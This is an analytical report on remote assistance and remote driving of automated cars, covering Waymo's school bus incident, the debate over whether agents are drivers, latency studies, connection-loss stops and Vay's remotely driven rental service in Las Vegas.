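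Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This may well reflect a real improvement, but the period includes the summer vacation, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing a violation. The lack of citations also doesn't show whether the cars have become better at rejecting wrong answers, agents have made fewer mistakes, or the cars now ask fewer questions about buses.

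### Whether agents do part of the driving

Koopman believes the companies' account of authority is misleading. On February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified at a Senate hearing that the vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task. Koopman replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being "in charge" of a task is not the same as performing it. A system could have formal authority over the whole task while a person does some of the work.

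Koopman's main example is a traffic light. He argues that an agent who tells the car what color the light is is completing the driving task and therefore has a driving role. He says that a reported Waymo mishap involved this kind of help. Waymo had described its agents' information as "just one additional input". Koopman answered that an accelerator pedal is one input too, since computers have for decades combined its signal with others to set the torque at the wheels, and the person pressing it is still driving.

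The pedal comparison shows that calling something an input does not settle who is driving. It is weaker evidence that agents are drivers, because someone pressing a pedal watches the road and constantly adjusts the pressure, while a Waymo agent answers a question and may be helping another car seconds later. A remote driver can also overrule the ADS, which Waymo says its agents cannot do.

Koopman also suggests that a Waymo requesting help could be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds and then return to Level 4. This description fits the known facts less well, because a Level 2 driver must supervise continuously and a Waymo agent does not have to. While the ADS waits for an answer, it remains responsible for braking if a pedestrian appears.

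J3016 also counts against the traffic light example, at least as a matter of definition, because SAE International classes identifying the empty bag as assistance. Koopman's argument is more persuasive as a description of who does the work. On East Oltorf Street, the ADS steered, controlled the speed and watched for collisions. The agent classified the bus's signals, and the car appears to have moved because of that classification, so "one additional input" understates the agent's part in that one decision.

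Koopman had read the industry's 2023 best practice as leaving full responsibility for safe operation with the vehicle. In 2026 he wrote about what agents do in practice and argued that what matters is whether the car and its agent are acceptably safe together. That question doesn't depend on whether agents are called drivers.

Waymo's fullest reply is its letter to Markey, dated February 17. The letter comes close to the written statement Koopman had said he would like to see, that the agents are not drivers. Waymo wrote that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" and that nobody can start driving one of its cars remotely. It added that requests for advice aren't designed to help with real-time collision avoidance, which the ADS handles alone. This does not contradict Koopman's narrower claim that the driving sometimes depends on an agent's judgment.

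Miller defends remote assistance on different grounds. He compares the agents to air traffic controllers, who help pilots without flying their planes. In his view, a system is well designed if it detects when it can't reliably interpret a scene and requests help. Without that help, a car might stop whenever a scene was ambiguous, or drive on with too much confidence in its interpretation.

Miller is right that guidance and control are different jobs, but air traffic control is a poor model for a right of refusal. Pilots must normally follow a controller's instructions, except in an emergency, whereas the companies say their vehicles can ignore an agent. Pilots also depend on controllers for information they often cannot confirm, such as the position of an aircraft hidden by cloud, so a controller can cause a collision without touching a plane's controls. Miller and Koopman both wrote before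 the NTSB published its findings. The Austin car requested help with an ambiguous scene, as Miller recommends, then made an illegal maneuver after receiving the wrong answer.

### Which refusals the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for refusals based on a physical obstacle. An ADS that detects and avoids cyclists in ordinary traffic can use the same abilities to reject or delay a path that would hit one. Waymo's video shows a car doing so, and several companies describe the same design. But the public evidence is mostly the companies' own statements and a demonstration Waymo chose to publish. None of the seven letters reports how often agents suggest unsafe paths or how many of those paths the vehicles reject.

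According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called 911 after a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, California, and later gave the car directions to move to the curb. The ADS could use its sensors to check that the space at the curb was free. But the NTSB's account gives no sign that the directions were wrong, so the case doesn't show what the car would have done with bad ones.

Waymo's testing and auditing offer limited support for the second premise. The company says it validates the system in every software release, including its ability to refuse unsafe paths. Yet the August 2025 release introduced the school bus defect and still reached the road, so this validation can miss serious changes in behavior. TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo's remote assistance program in 2025, examined training, working practices, cybersecurity, and whether the agents' work counted as assistance under the industry's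 best practice. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention any test in which agents deliberately gave the cars wrong answers, which would be the most direct evidence.

There is no comparable public evidence that a car can reliably reject a wrong answer about what something means, and in the documented Austin case it apparently did not. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens. Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to a statement by Peña quoted in Education Week (2026), and agents may have answered many questions about them correctly, but those answers would not test the companies' claim that the vehicle will catch an agent's mistake.

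Collision avoidance provides some protection after a car accepts a wrong answer. Waymo noted in the recall report that its cars could detect and avoid people while passing a stopped bus, so a car might brake for a child who stepped out in plain view. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may appear too late for braking to help. An ADS that refuses advice only when it detects a hazard would not refuse before the child becomes visible.

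The ADS can often prevent an agent's mistake from causing a collision with something it has detected, but a human mistake can therefore still cause unsafe driving in other cases. When the advice concerns the meaning of a signal or a closed lane, the agent may in practice make the decision, even though the ADS is formally able to refuse. A second agent could review the riskiest answers, but two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake. The car could also remain stopped for a school bus until its own sensors detect that the signals are off, whatever an agent says. The ADS would then actually refuse mistaken advice to proceed, but the car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

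## How a person drives a car over a network

An ADS may catch an assistance agent's mistake. A remotely driven car does not need an ADS, and without one it has little on board to correct a remote driver's mistakes except features such as automatic emergency braking. The remote driver also sees everything slightly late, and each command takes additional time to reach the car.

Driving is a control loop. The driver looks at the road, turns the wheel or presses a pedal, sees how the car responds and makes a correction. In remote driving, each correction has to cross a network.

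### From the camera to the wheels

Cameras on the car record video of its surroundings. A mobile connection usually cannot carry raw video, so a computer in the car compresses it before sending it. A computer at the driving station decompresses the video and shows it on a screen. As the driver responds with the steering wheel and pedals, the station sends their positions to the car in short messages. The car must have "drive-by-wire", meaning electronic control of steering and braking, as *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving* (2022) explains. Actuators, the motors and valves that carry out electronic commands, then turn the wheels or apply the brakes.

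*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports delays measured in Luxembourg City using a modified Kia Soul with a wide-angle camera and an ordinary 5G phone as its modem. An event in front of the camera took 202 milliseconds on average to appear on the driver's screen, with individual readings from about 150 to more than 300. Sending a command to the car and getting a reply took 47 milliseconds. If half of that was the outward trip, the full loop from camera to screen and back to the car took about 225 milliseconds, excluding the driver's reaction and the movement of the actuators. The steering took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a command.

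Most of the delay in the picture came from handling the video. A plain network round trip in the Luxembourg tests took 28 milliseconds. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, found a similar pattern in Modena, Italy. Their camera, compression software and screen took 150 to 160 milliseconds in a laboratory. A 5G connection typically added 18 to 20 milliseconds, and a short-range link to roadside radios added two or three. A faster mobile network would therefore shorten the total delay only slightly without faster video processing.

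The network matters more for reliability. A car can send its video over several networks at once, so the picture continues as long as they don't all fail at the same time. The Modena researchers sent every data packet over both 5G and the roadside radios while driving laps at an average of 30 kilometers per hour. The roadside link was faster for about 97% of the packets they compared, but it failed abruptly where buildings blocked the signal or the car left the radios' range. 5G covered the whole route, although the share of packets it delivered fell to about 90% in some dense streets and at complex intersections.

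### Steady and varying delay

Drivers can learn to allow for a steady delay by starting each turn a little early if, say, the car always responds 200 milliseconds late. But if the delay varies between 150 and 400 milliseconds, they can't know how early to start. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, and the car then swings too far when both commands take effect. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports that delay also degraded the performance of a simulated system that used camera images to keep a car in its lane without a human driver.

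The delay can be much longer than average. In Luxembourg, the round trip for a command averaged 47 milliseconds but occasionally took 80 or even 120. Software can even out the delay by holding back pictures that arrive early, but the driver then typically sees an older picture.

The evidence on how variable delay affects drivers is mixed. Cauchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. However, Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019) found in *Teleoperation*, a simulator study of 28 people, that variable delay did not necessarily worsen driving. The size of the variation probably matters, since a driver may not notice a few extra milliseconds but cannot avoid an obstacle that a frozen picture hides.

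### How far the car travels before it responds

The distance a car covers during the delay is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 13.4 meters per second. With a full-loop delay of 300 milliseconds, it moves 4.0 meters before a command based on what the driver saw takes effect. The table excludes the driver's reaction time.

| Speed | Distance in 300 milliseconds | Distance in 500 milliseconds |
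|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |

If a driver in the car takes one second to react, a car going 30 miles per hour travels 13.4 meters before it starts braking. If a remote driver reacts just as quickly but has a 300-millisecond round-trip delay, the car travels 17.4 meters. The remote driver would have to slow to about 23 miles per hour to start braking within 13.4 meters.

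Four meters can matter a great deal, because a braking car loses much of its speed near the end of the stop. Suppose a driver on board brakes at 6.5 meters per second squared, a fairly hard stop, and halts just short of a pedestrian. The remote driver's car, braking equally hard but starting 4.0 meters later, would reach the pedestrian at about 16 miles per hour:

√(2 × 6.5 × 4.0) = 7.2 meters per second

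At 2 miles per hour, the same delay adds only 0.3 meters, about the length of a shoe.

### How drivers cope

Neumeier and colleagues compared how people drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in tasks such as parking and steering between pylons. The 150-millisecond delay did not significantly impair driving. At 300 milliseconds, people drove clearly worse, especially among the pylons, though they often managed simpler or slower tasks.

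*Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) describes four experiments with longer drives and a wider range of delays. In three of them, a total of 114 people drove simulators through a town and along faster rural roads, with latencies from 74 to 289 milliseconds. They had to react to hazards, including a child who ran out from behind a bus. In the fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real car on a test track 36 kilometers away, with full-loop latencies of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds.

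Jernberg and Andersson concluded that people could manage a delay of up to 289 milliseconds after a short learning period. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the participants repeated the same course and learned where to expect hazards. One participant described braking wherever a car might appear.

The experiments also showed that drivers are bad at recognizing delay in their connection. The researchers did not tell 88 of the simulator drivers that the delay would change, and only three of those drivers said they had suspected it. Others blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or oversensitive steering. Most people who drove the real car noticed that something had changed when the delay was 495 milliseconds, but one person could not tell any of the three delays apart.

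Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested longer delays together with poorer video. Each of their 25 participants completed five simulator drives past obstacles such as roadworks and pedestrians. The simulator itself had a delay of about 413 milliseconds, and the researchers added either 100 or 300 more. With the longer delay, drivers reversed the steering wheel more often, which suggests they were making more corrections. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were rare and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55 times, so the study cannot show whether the extra delay caused more crashes.

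With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better of the two degraded video settings, average speed stayed within 2 kilometers per hour of the best case. The researchers treat this as acceptable performance, but it also means that drivers did not slow down much to compensate for the delay. The researchers also report that heart rates rose. This result calls for caution because their statistics show longer intervals between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate.

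In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 of Vay's trainee remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas. Hans worked for Vay. A safety driver sat in the car and could take over. Over 14,292 kilometers, safety drivers intervened 183 times because of the trainee's driving, about once every 78 kilometers. The rate fell steeply during a trainee's first 400 kilometers and then leveled off. Only two interventions prevented a situation with a significant chance of damage to the car, and far more involved milder problems such as missing a stop sign.

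Beginners often braked late for signs. In a separate survey of 19 remote drivers, 11 named braking as a challenge. Latency is part of the reason, but a remote driver also cannot feel the car slow down and may misjudge speed and distance on a screen. The study of beginners shows that experience helps, but not how much risk remote driving adds, because it did not compare the trainees with people driving the same streets from inside the car.

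None of these studies establishes a safe limit on delay for every situation. Jernberg and Andersson found that earlier research proposed limits ranging from 170 milliseconds to 500 for simple, slow tasks. Researchers generally considered continuous driving impossible above 700 milliseconds.

### The same delay in remote assistance

In the letters published with Interiano's, Waymo says it has never used remote driving because remote driving is "far more sensitive to latency" than remote assistance. Its median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds from its American centers and 250 from those abroad. If the delay is equal in both directions, the full loop takes about 300 and 500 milliseconds, respectively. Both are slower than the remote driving loops in Luxembourg and Sweden, though Waymo may measure latency differently.

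Delay can be much longer from the vehicle to the person than in the other direction. Information from a Motional vehicle takes 300 milliseconds to reach an agent, and the answer takes 80 to return, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports similar figures for remote driving, about 300 milliseconds from the vehicle and 100 back to it. Video is probably the main reason, because it contains far more data than a command and takes time to process.

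| System | What the figure covers | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote assistance** | | |
| Waymo, American centers | One-way, median | 150 ms |
| Waymo, centers abroad | One-way, median | 250 ms |
| Nuro | One-way | 200 ms |
| May Mobility | One-way, usual range and worst case | 100–140 ms; 500 ms |
| Motional | One-way, to the agent and back to the vehicle | 300 ms; 80 ms |
| **Remote driving** | | |
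| Luxembourg test car | One-way, camera to screen, average | 202 ms |
| Modena test system | One-way, camera to screen, including the radio link | about 150–180 ms |
| Swedish test car | Full loop, lowest the researchers could achieve | 155 ms |

Remote assistance is less sensitive to delay than remote driving because the ADS keeps steering and braking while it waits for an agent's answer. In remote driving, every correction comes from the driver over the network, and a late one can put the car in the wrong place. A faster connection does not explain the difference, since the delay figures for the two models overlap.

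Markey's office pointed out that latency from Waymo's foreign centers was two-thirds higher than from its American ones. That difference would be serious for a remote driver, but it matters much less for an agent who needs several seconds to study a scene. If the agent takes four seconds, the whole exchange lasts about 4.3 seconds from an American center and 4.5 seconds from a foreign one.

The office also suggested that May Mobility's worst-case latency might be too slow for useful guidance in a dangerous situation. It cited Neumeier and colleagues' result at 300 milliseconds, but the participants in that study were driving rather than giving guidance. As the office acknowledged, no research has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The companies say their vehicles do not rely on agents to prevent collisions, so a half-second delay should not by itself cause one.

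Delay also affects remote assistance, because an answer can be out of date when it arrives. Suppose a worker at a construction site is waving traffic through when the agent looks at the screen. The agent replies that the car can proceed, but by then the worker has raised a stop sign. The ADS should notice if someone has since stepped into its path, but it may miss the worker's new signal, because the worker may be what it could not interpret in the first place.

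A faster network would help little, because most of the wait is the agent's thinking time. A time limit on answers, such as the one May Mobility uses to block expired commands, addresses the problem more directly. The limit has to be short enough for scenes that change quickly, but not so short that it rejects most useful answers.

### Speed caps, link checks and emergency braking

Remote driving systems limit speed because a slower car covers less ground during any delay. Testouri and colleagues judged their Luxembourg system safe below 20 kilometers per hour (about 12 miles per hour). Vay's Las Vegas study used streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour, in dry weather and daylight. Tesla lets staff take direct control of a robotaxi only as a last resort, from a standstill or very low speed, and caps the car at 10 miles per hour. A low cap is a drawback on a fast road, where other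 drivers may not expect a car moving so slowly.

Tesla's system also checks connection quality before it accepts a command. A check at the start of a drive isn't enough, because the car may enter an area with poor coverage a minute later. Vay's driving station displays the current latency, and the system can stop the car if the delay passes a set threshold. The automatic stop is important because few of Jernberg and Andersson's participants noticed when their connection slowed.

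Automatic emergency braking reacts without waiting for the network, so it can help when a remote driver responds too late, but it cannot take over driving. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, point out that it is meant to reduce harm when a collision is imminent and does not guarantee that the car will avoid one. Lane-keeping and cruise control can steer or manage speed for longer, but they need a supervising driver, and the car has none after it loses its connection.

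### When the connection fails

A remotely driven car has to stop if it loses its driver. Without an ADS, it can brake and perhaps turn on its hazard lights, but it can't pull over safely, because that requires finding an empty space, checking for cyclists and other traffic, and steering into the space while watching for changes. The car may therefore stop in its lane.

A car with an ADS may also end up stopped in a live lane, but it can first keep driving and look for a better place to stop, as Waymo says its cars do.

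Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to make it safer for a car to stop when it loses its connection to the remote driver. The driving station displays the path the car would follow if the connection failed, and the driver must drive so that this path stays clear. The method works only if the car can still steer along the path. Someone may also step into the path after the driver loses the video, and the method doesn't protect traffic behind the car.

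Brettin and colleagues studied the risk that a remotely driven vehicle will be hit from behind when it loses its connection and brakes. They simulated this in about 186,000 starting scenes taken from drone recordings of a straight city street. The leading vehicle braked at 3.41 meters per second squared, and the driver behind began braking after a set reaction time. They ran each scene with two models of how that driver would brake. With a one-second reaction time, 8 to 9% of the scenes ended in a collision, depending on the model. With a two-second reaction time, 49 to 73% did.

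Gentler braking gave the driver behind more time to react. When the leading vehicle braked half as hard, collisions fell to about 1% if the driver behind reacted in one second, and to between 19 and 35% if the reaction took two seconds. However, gentler braking would also increase the stopping distance at 50 kilometers per hour from about 28 meters to 56, raising the risk of hitting something ahead while nobody is watching the road.

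The percentages do not predict how often remotely driven cars will crash, because many scenes came from consecutive moments in the same journey, and the simulation did not estimate how often connections fail or how often another vehicle is close behind. It also assumed that the following driver braked fairly gently, which probably raised the collision rate. But when both vehicles braked at 6.5 meters per second squared, with a one-second reaction time, about 10% of the scenes still ended in a collision. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that bringing the car to a stop automatically does not guarantee safety.

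Regulators have left developers to decide much of how a vehicle should respond to a lost connection. Brettin and colleagues report that Germany's rules for remote driving require a system, separate from automatic emergency braking, for reaching a minimal risk condition, but do not specify what that system must be able to do. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in the United Kingdom, recognized that a vehicle stopped in its lane might be hit from behind. It recommended that companies address lost connections in their safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

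## Vay's remotely driven rental cars

Vay rents out electric cars in Las Vegas. A remote driver brings the empty car to the customer and can collect it afterward, but the customer drives it during the rental.

### How control changes hands

According to Vay's *Help & FAQ*, a customer requests delivery by placing a pin on the app's map. The app reserves a car, but the car can't move until a remote driver is free, so the request waits in a queue at busy times. The remote driver then connects to the empty car and takes control. The customer can follow the car on the map as it approaches. The driver may stop around the corner if traffic or parking rules prevent a stop at the pin.

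Control passes to the customer while the car is standing still. The customer unlocks it with the app and sits in the driver's seat, and the remote driver greets them over a speaker in the car. The customer has to wait for the remote driver, who still controls the car, to confirm the handover before driving away.

If the customer is late, the remote driver waits a few minutes and then parks nearby if possible. The customer then finds the car on the map and unlocks it. The instructions don't mention a spoken handover in this case. Some places, such as hotel valet areas on the Las Vegas Strip, have no suitable parking nearby, so the customer has to be there when the car arrives.

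During their part of the trip, customers steer, brake and watch the road themselves, as in ordinary driving. They need a driver's license and pay any traffic fines. The remote driver is "completely disconnected" by then, as Vay puts it, and can't step in if the customer makes a mistake. Customers who need help have to contact support through the app.

Vay still has some remote powers during this time. Its staff can lock and unlock the doors, and the car can report its location and the distance it has traveled. Under Vay's *Terms and Conditions for Customers*, revised in March 2026, the company may also end a rental remotely and lock the car if an unauthorized person drives it or the rental exceeds 12 hours. The FAQ gives the limit as 12 hours in one place and 24 in another. None of this is remote driving, because none of it is part of the driving task. The terms don't require Vay to wait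 until the car is parked before ending a rental. Vay presumably would wait, but a written rule would be better.

At the end of the trip, the customer can park in a legal space within the service area and walk away, or hand the car over to a remote driver through a service called Remote Valet. To use Remote Valet, the customer pulls over, requests it in the app and stays in the car while a remote driver connects, which can take a few minutes. The remote driver says over the speaker when it is safe to get out. Vay says a remote driver can't take over while a door is open or someone is inside, so remote drivers can be connected and talking to the customer before they can drive the car.

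Once the customer gets out and closes the door, the remote driver can take control and either park the car or drive it to the next customer. Under Vay's terms, the trip ends only when the customer has parked properly or a remote driver has taken control. A customer who leaves before then breaks the terms and may have to pay a penalty. The rule matters because nobody is driving the car for a moment, and it could be standing in a busy pickup area.

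Both handovers are simpler than in Level 3 automation, where a person may have to take over from the system while the car is moving. A Vay customer has time to adjust the seat and mirrors first, and a remote driver can look around before setting off. But Delivery and Remote Valet operate only from 5 a.m. to 12:30 a.m., and if no remote driver is free, a customer who wants to end a trip has to wait or find a parking space.

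### The driving station and the car

*Our remote driving-first approach*, an article by Hans, Walter and Ross for Vay from around the time of its commercial launch, describes a driving station with screens, a steering wheel, pedals, the usual steering-column switches and a copy of the car's instrument display. The driver also operates the turn signals and windshield wipers. Microphones on the car send traffic sounds to the driver's headphones, so the driver can hear a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

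Vay adds sensors, antennas, modems and its own safety controllers to a production car model that regulators have already approved. 105.7 Maxima's *Vay Grows Remote-Driving Rental Fleet to 175 Cars in Las Vegas* (2026) identifies the model as the Kia eNiro. Vay says the system relies mainly on cameras, which keeps hardware costs low.

A safety controller in the station and another in the car oversee the commands that pass between station and car. According to Hans and colleagues, Vay develops the controllers' components to levels as high as ASIL D, the strictest in the main international standard for preventing dangerous electronic failures in cars. The rating reflects how carefully engineers have guarded against such failures, and doesn't measure how well a remote driver can judge the speed of an oncoming car on a screen.

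Each car connects to several mobile networks at once and has backup channels for some functions. Its system prioritizes the driver's view and control of the vehicle. These measures protect better against a single fault than against an event that disrupts several networks together, such as a citywide power outage.

Vay also restricts where and how fast its remote drivers can go. It checks an area's mobile coverage before adding it to the service. A customer may drive the car outside the remote driving area but must return it there to end the trip. According to NVIDIA's 2024 article *Driving Mobility Forward, Vay Brings Advanced Automotive Solutions to Roads*, remote driving excludes highways and interstates and has a top speed of 26 miles per hour. At that speed, a car travels about 3.5 meters during a full-loop delay of 300 milliseconds.

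The current limit may be different. Vay's *How we train our Remote Drivers for safety* says the company limits both turning speed and top speed, but it gives no figures. Vay's study of trainees in Las Vegas used streets with speed limits of up to 35 miles per hour. If a 26-mile-per-hour cap still applied there, a Vay car would be noticeably slower than the traffic around it.

### What happens in an emergency stop

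If the connection fails or becomes too slow, the car performs what Hans and colleagues call a minimum risk maneuver, without waiting for the remote driver. The car measures the delay and how long it lasts, then slows down, turns on its hazard lights and, if necessary, stops.

Vay set the thresholds by running more than 1,000 tests on private ground. Its engineers added different amounts of delay while remote drivers performed various maneuvers, and identified the range in which the drivers could still control the car safely. The article doesn't include the thresholds.

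Vay presents human judgment as the main advantage of its approach. In MathWorks' *Startup Spotlight* (2024), Karsten Gordon, who leads the company's embedded software team, says a person can handle complex maneuvers such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. He argues that this builds trust because no machine is making abstract decisions. Vegas Inc's *Rideshare car drop-off service searching for a hybrid niche in Las Vegas* reports that a human drives a Vay car at all times, either remotely or from the driver's seat.

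The emergency stop is an exception. If the car loses its connection halfway through that left turn, the onboard system has to brake without the remote driver's judgment. Stopping may be the best option available, but it could leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

The testing company TÜV SÜD examined Vay's system for more than a year before the first drives without anyone in the car. Vay's *Background information on the TÜV SÜD endorsement* says the assessors reviewed its risk analyses and safety documents, then tested the relevant driving functions in real and simulated situations. They paid particular attention to communication between the car and the station and concluded that Vay had sufficiently met the requirements for functional safety and cybersecurity. This is better evidence than the company's own assurances, but the assessment dates from 2022, before the Las Vegas service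 began, and could not show how often remote drivers would crash in daily operation.

### Hiring and training remote drivers

Vay requires its remote drivers to have a clean American driver's license and at least two years of professional driving experience. These requirements are stricter than Waymo's for its assistance agents, which is reasonable because a remote driver has to react to hazards in real time.

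Vay says the training has four modules. Trainees first learn the system and its safety rules. They then qualify as safety drivers, which includes practice in taking control and tests of how quickly they respond. In the third, they drive remotely on private ground and practice hard braking, swerving and emergency stops. Finally, they drive on public streets under supervision and take theory and practical tests.

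Trainees first drive remotely on public streets with a trainer beside them. They continue with a safety driver in the car, who can intervene and gives detailed feedback. Vay also teaches them how to hand a car to a customer, collect one through Remote Valet and drive at night. Certified drivers have regular performance reviews and must recertify every year.

In Vay's Las Vegas study, trainees needed fewer interventions as they gained experience, which supports a long period of supervision. But the study took place in daylight, and the service operates until half past midnight. The study doesn't show how well trainees learn to drive in the dark, when a camera image may be harder to read.

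A remote driver who meets an unusual situation can call an operations manager for guidance. This role resembles remote assistance in some respects, but the manager advises a human driver rather than an ADS. Vay also trains its drivers to deal with the police, who may want to pull over a car with nobody inside.

### From Hamburg to Las Vegas

Vay (2025) says it was founded in Berlin in 2018, although Hans and colleagues give 2019. The company originally planned to open its service in Germany. In October 2021 it partnered with the city of Hamburg, and Hamburg Business (2021) reported that customers in the outlying district of Bergedorf would be able to order remotely driven cars in 2022. The city's transport senator hoped the service would help areas with limited public transportation.

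The plan took longer than expected. In December 2022, Hamburg's transport authority gave Vay an exemption permit to test cars without a safety driver in a defined part of Bergedorf. By then, Vay had been driving cars remotely in Berlin and Hamburg for more than three years, always with a safety driver on board. In February 2023, it drove a car with nobody inside on a public road in Hamburg, which it describes as a first for Europe. The test drives followed a route Vay had set in advance, so they were much more limited than a public rental service.

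Vay opened a commercial service in the United States while it still had no approval for one in Hamburg, as e-medienportal's *Las Vegas statt Hamburg-Bergedorf* reported. It removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas cars in November 2023 and began commercial rentals in January 2024, around the University of Nevada campus and the downtown Arts District.

Thomas von der Ohe, Vay's chief executive, told the European Investment Bank that the big change was "taking out the physical driver", and that only Waymo had done this in the United States. The comparison is loose because Vay moved the driver to an office rather than replacing the driver with an ADS, as Waymo did.

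Vay's Las Vegas service grew slowly at first and then much faster. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2025) reported that the service had started with two cars and had 50 by March 2025. Vay had also opened a workshop in nearby Henderson that could equip up to 16 cars a week. The later figures in the table come from Vay itself, the most recent from a press release dated April 29 (Vay, 2026).

| Date | Cars in Las Vegas | Reported use since launch |
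|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2 | Commercial service begins |
| March 2025 | 50 | More than 10,000 riders |
| July 2025 | Growing toward 100 | More than 17,000 trips |
| End of 2025 | 100 | No figure given |
| April 2026 | 175 | More than 60,000 rides |

Customers took an average of about 940 trips a month in the first 18 months and nearly 4,800 a month over the next nine. If the fleet averaged 100 cars during those nine months, each car was rented about one and a half times a day.

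These figures don't show how much remote driving took place. A rental counts as a ride even if the customer walks to a parked Vay car and parks it again at the end, with no remote driver involved. A rental that includes both delivery and Remote Valet needs a remote driver twice. Some customers have a financial reason to avoid the remote part of the service, because delivery costs $2.99 and Vay's promise that a rental will cost at least 50% less than ride-hailing applies only when customers both pick up and park the car themselves.

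By April 2026, Vay had moved into a larger office in downtown Las Vegas and extended deliveries to the northeast of the city. It reported an average delivery wait of less than 10 minutes. It was also increasing its staff "into the hundreds", including more remote drivers, but didn't say how many of them were remote drivers. The number of remote drivers limits how many cars can be driven remotely at the same time.

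### Vay in Europe after the German ordinance

Germany's remote driving ordinance has been in force since December 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. Before that, a company needed an individual exemption permit to drive cars remotely on public roads there. Germany already had a 2021 law for Level 4 vehicles (Taylor Wessing, 2026), but that law deals with cars that drive themselves, and Vay's cars are driven remotely by a person.

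The ordinance gave Vay a standard way to seek approval for a commercial service. When the German government presented the rules in July 2025, Vay said they would allow it to enter the market with car sharing and later extend remote driving to private cars and freight. It also planned to expand to other European countries.

Las Vegas nevertheless appears to be the only place where the public can rent a Vay car. Vay says in its FAQ that it is focusing on the Las Vegas Valley and has no immediate plans to expand. The April 2026 press release mentions expansion only to other American cities. The app is available in German app stores, and people aged 25 or older with German licenses can use the service, but only in Las Vegas.

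Vay's other European activities have been tests and partnerships. In early 2024 it was driving cars in Hamburg with nobody inside and in Berlin with safety drivers. In June 2024, according to the European Investment Bank, it announced a partnership with Poppy, a Belgian car-sharing company, to introduce remote driving in Belgium. Neither Vay's FAQ nor its April 2026 release lists a service with Poppy or mentions current tests in Hamburg or Berlin.

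### Who is exposed while the car is empty

Vay's cars carry no passengers while they are driven remotely to a customer, so a crash on the way can't injure a passenger. The cars can also brake hard without throwing anyone forward, and a lost connection won't trap a passenger in a car stopped in traffic.

The remote trips are probably short as well. Customers wait under 10 minutes on average, and at 26 miles per hour a car could travel at most 4.3 miles in 10 minutes, or less in city traffic. Most deliveries are therefore likely to be shorter than 4.3 miles, unless Vay has raised its speed limit considerably. The customer drives the longer journeys, including any on highways, with no network delay in the steering.

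An empty car can hit a pedestrian as hard as one with a passenger. A mistake by the remote driver or a failure of the connection could also injure cyclists, people in other cars or the customer waiting at the curb. Only the customer has agreed to Vay's terms, and many of the others will not know that the driver of the car beside them is in an office.

Delivery also adds traffic, since a car may travel several miles empty before the rental begins, a trip that isn't needed when customers walk to a parked car. Ride-hailing drivers also have to reach their customers, so Vay doesn't necessarily add more traffic than the service it hopes to replace. The risk to other road users depends on the total distance that remote drivers cover, which can't be determined from the number of rides alone.

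Safe Autonomy's *Vay deployment of tele driven cars* (2024), a blog post from the month the service opened, predicted that a car that lost its connection would stop in its lane. This is consistent with Vay's description, which mentions slowing down and turning on the hazard lights but not finding a safer place to stop. The post also raised the possibility that an earthquake or another large disruption could leave all the cars blocking emergency vehicles.

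A lost connection is unlikely to stop all 175 cars in traffic at once. A remote driver controls one car at a time, so no more cars could be stranded than there are remote drivers at work. The other cars would be parked or have customers at the wheel. This is an advantage over a robotaxi fleet that depends on a few agents to handle requests from many cars, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power outage. But a few stopped cars could still block an ambulance on a narrow street, and a remote driver could not move them until the connection returned.

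TechRadar's *Teledriving takes off* quotes Vay's claim that its system is "as safe as having someone in the driver's seat". Testing that claim would require comparing Vay's crashes per mile with those of ordinary drivers on similar streets. Vay's safety page describes its training, technical standards and research papers, but gives neither a crash rate nor the distance its remote drivers have covered.

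Safe Autonomy also warned that people might blame the remote driver for any crash, even if the technology contributed to it. A driver might brake too late because of inattention or because the video arrived late. To tell which, investigators would need a record of any video delay and of what the driver could see.

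## Cases between advice and driving

A Vay remote driver steers for a whole delivery, while a Waymo agent answers a question and moves on to another car. Other systems divide the work less clearly. In some, a person steers but the car can overrule them, and in others, the car follows a path that a person has set. Tesla's staff may advise a car, order it to move a short distance or drive it remotely.

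### Six ways to divide the work

An ADS senses its surroundings, plans what to do and carries out the plan by steering, accelerating and braking. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the research on remote support into six designs, according to which of these jobs a person takes over. It classes three as remote driving (direct control, shared control and trajectory guidance) and three as remote assistance (waypoint guidance, path selection and corrected perception).

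Direct control is the design Vay uses. The person sends the positions of a steering wheel and pedals, and the car carries them out.

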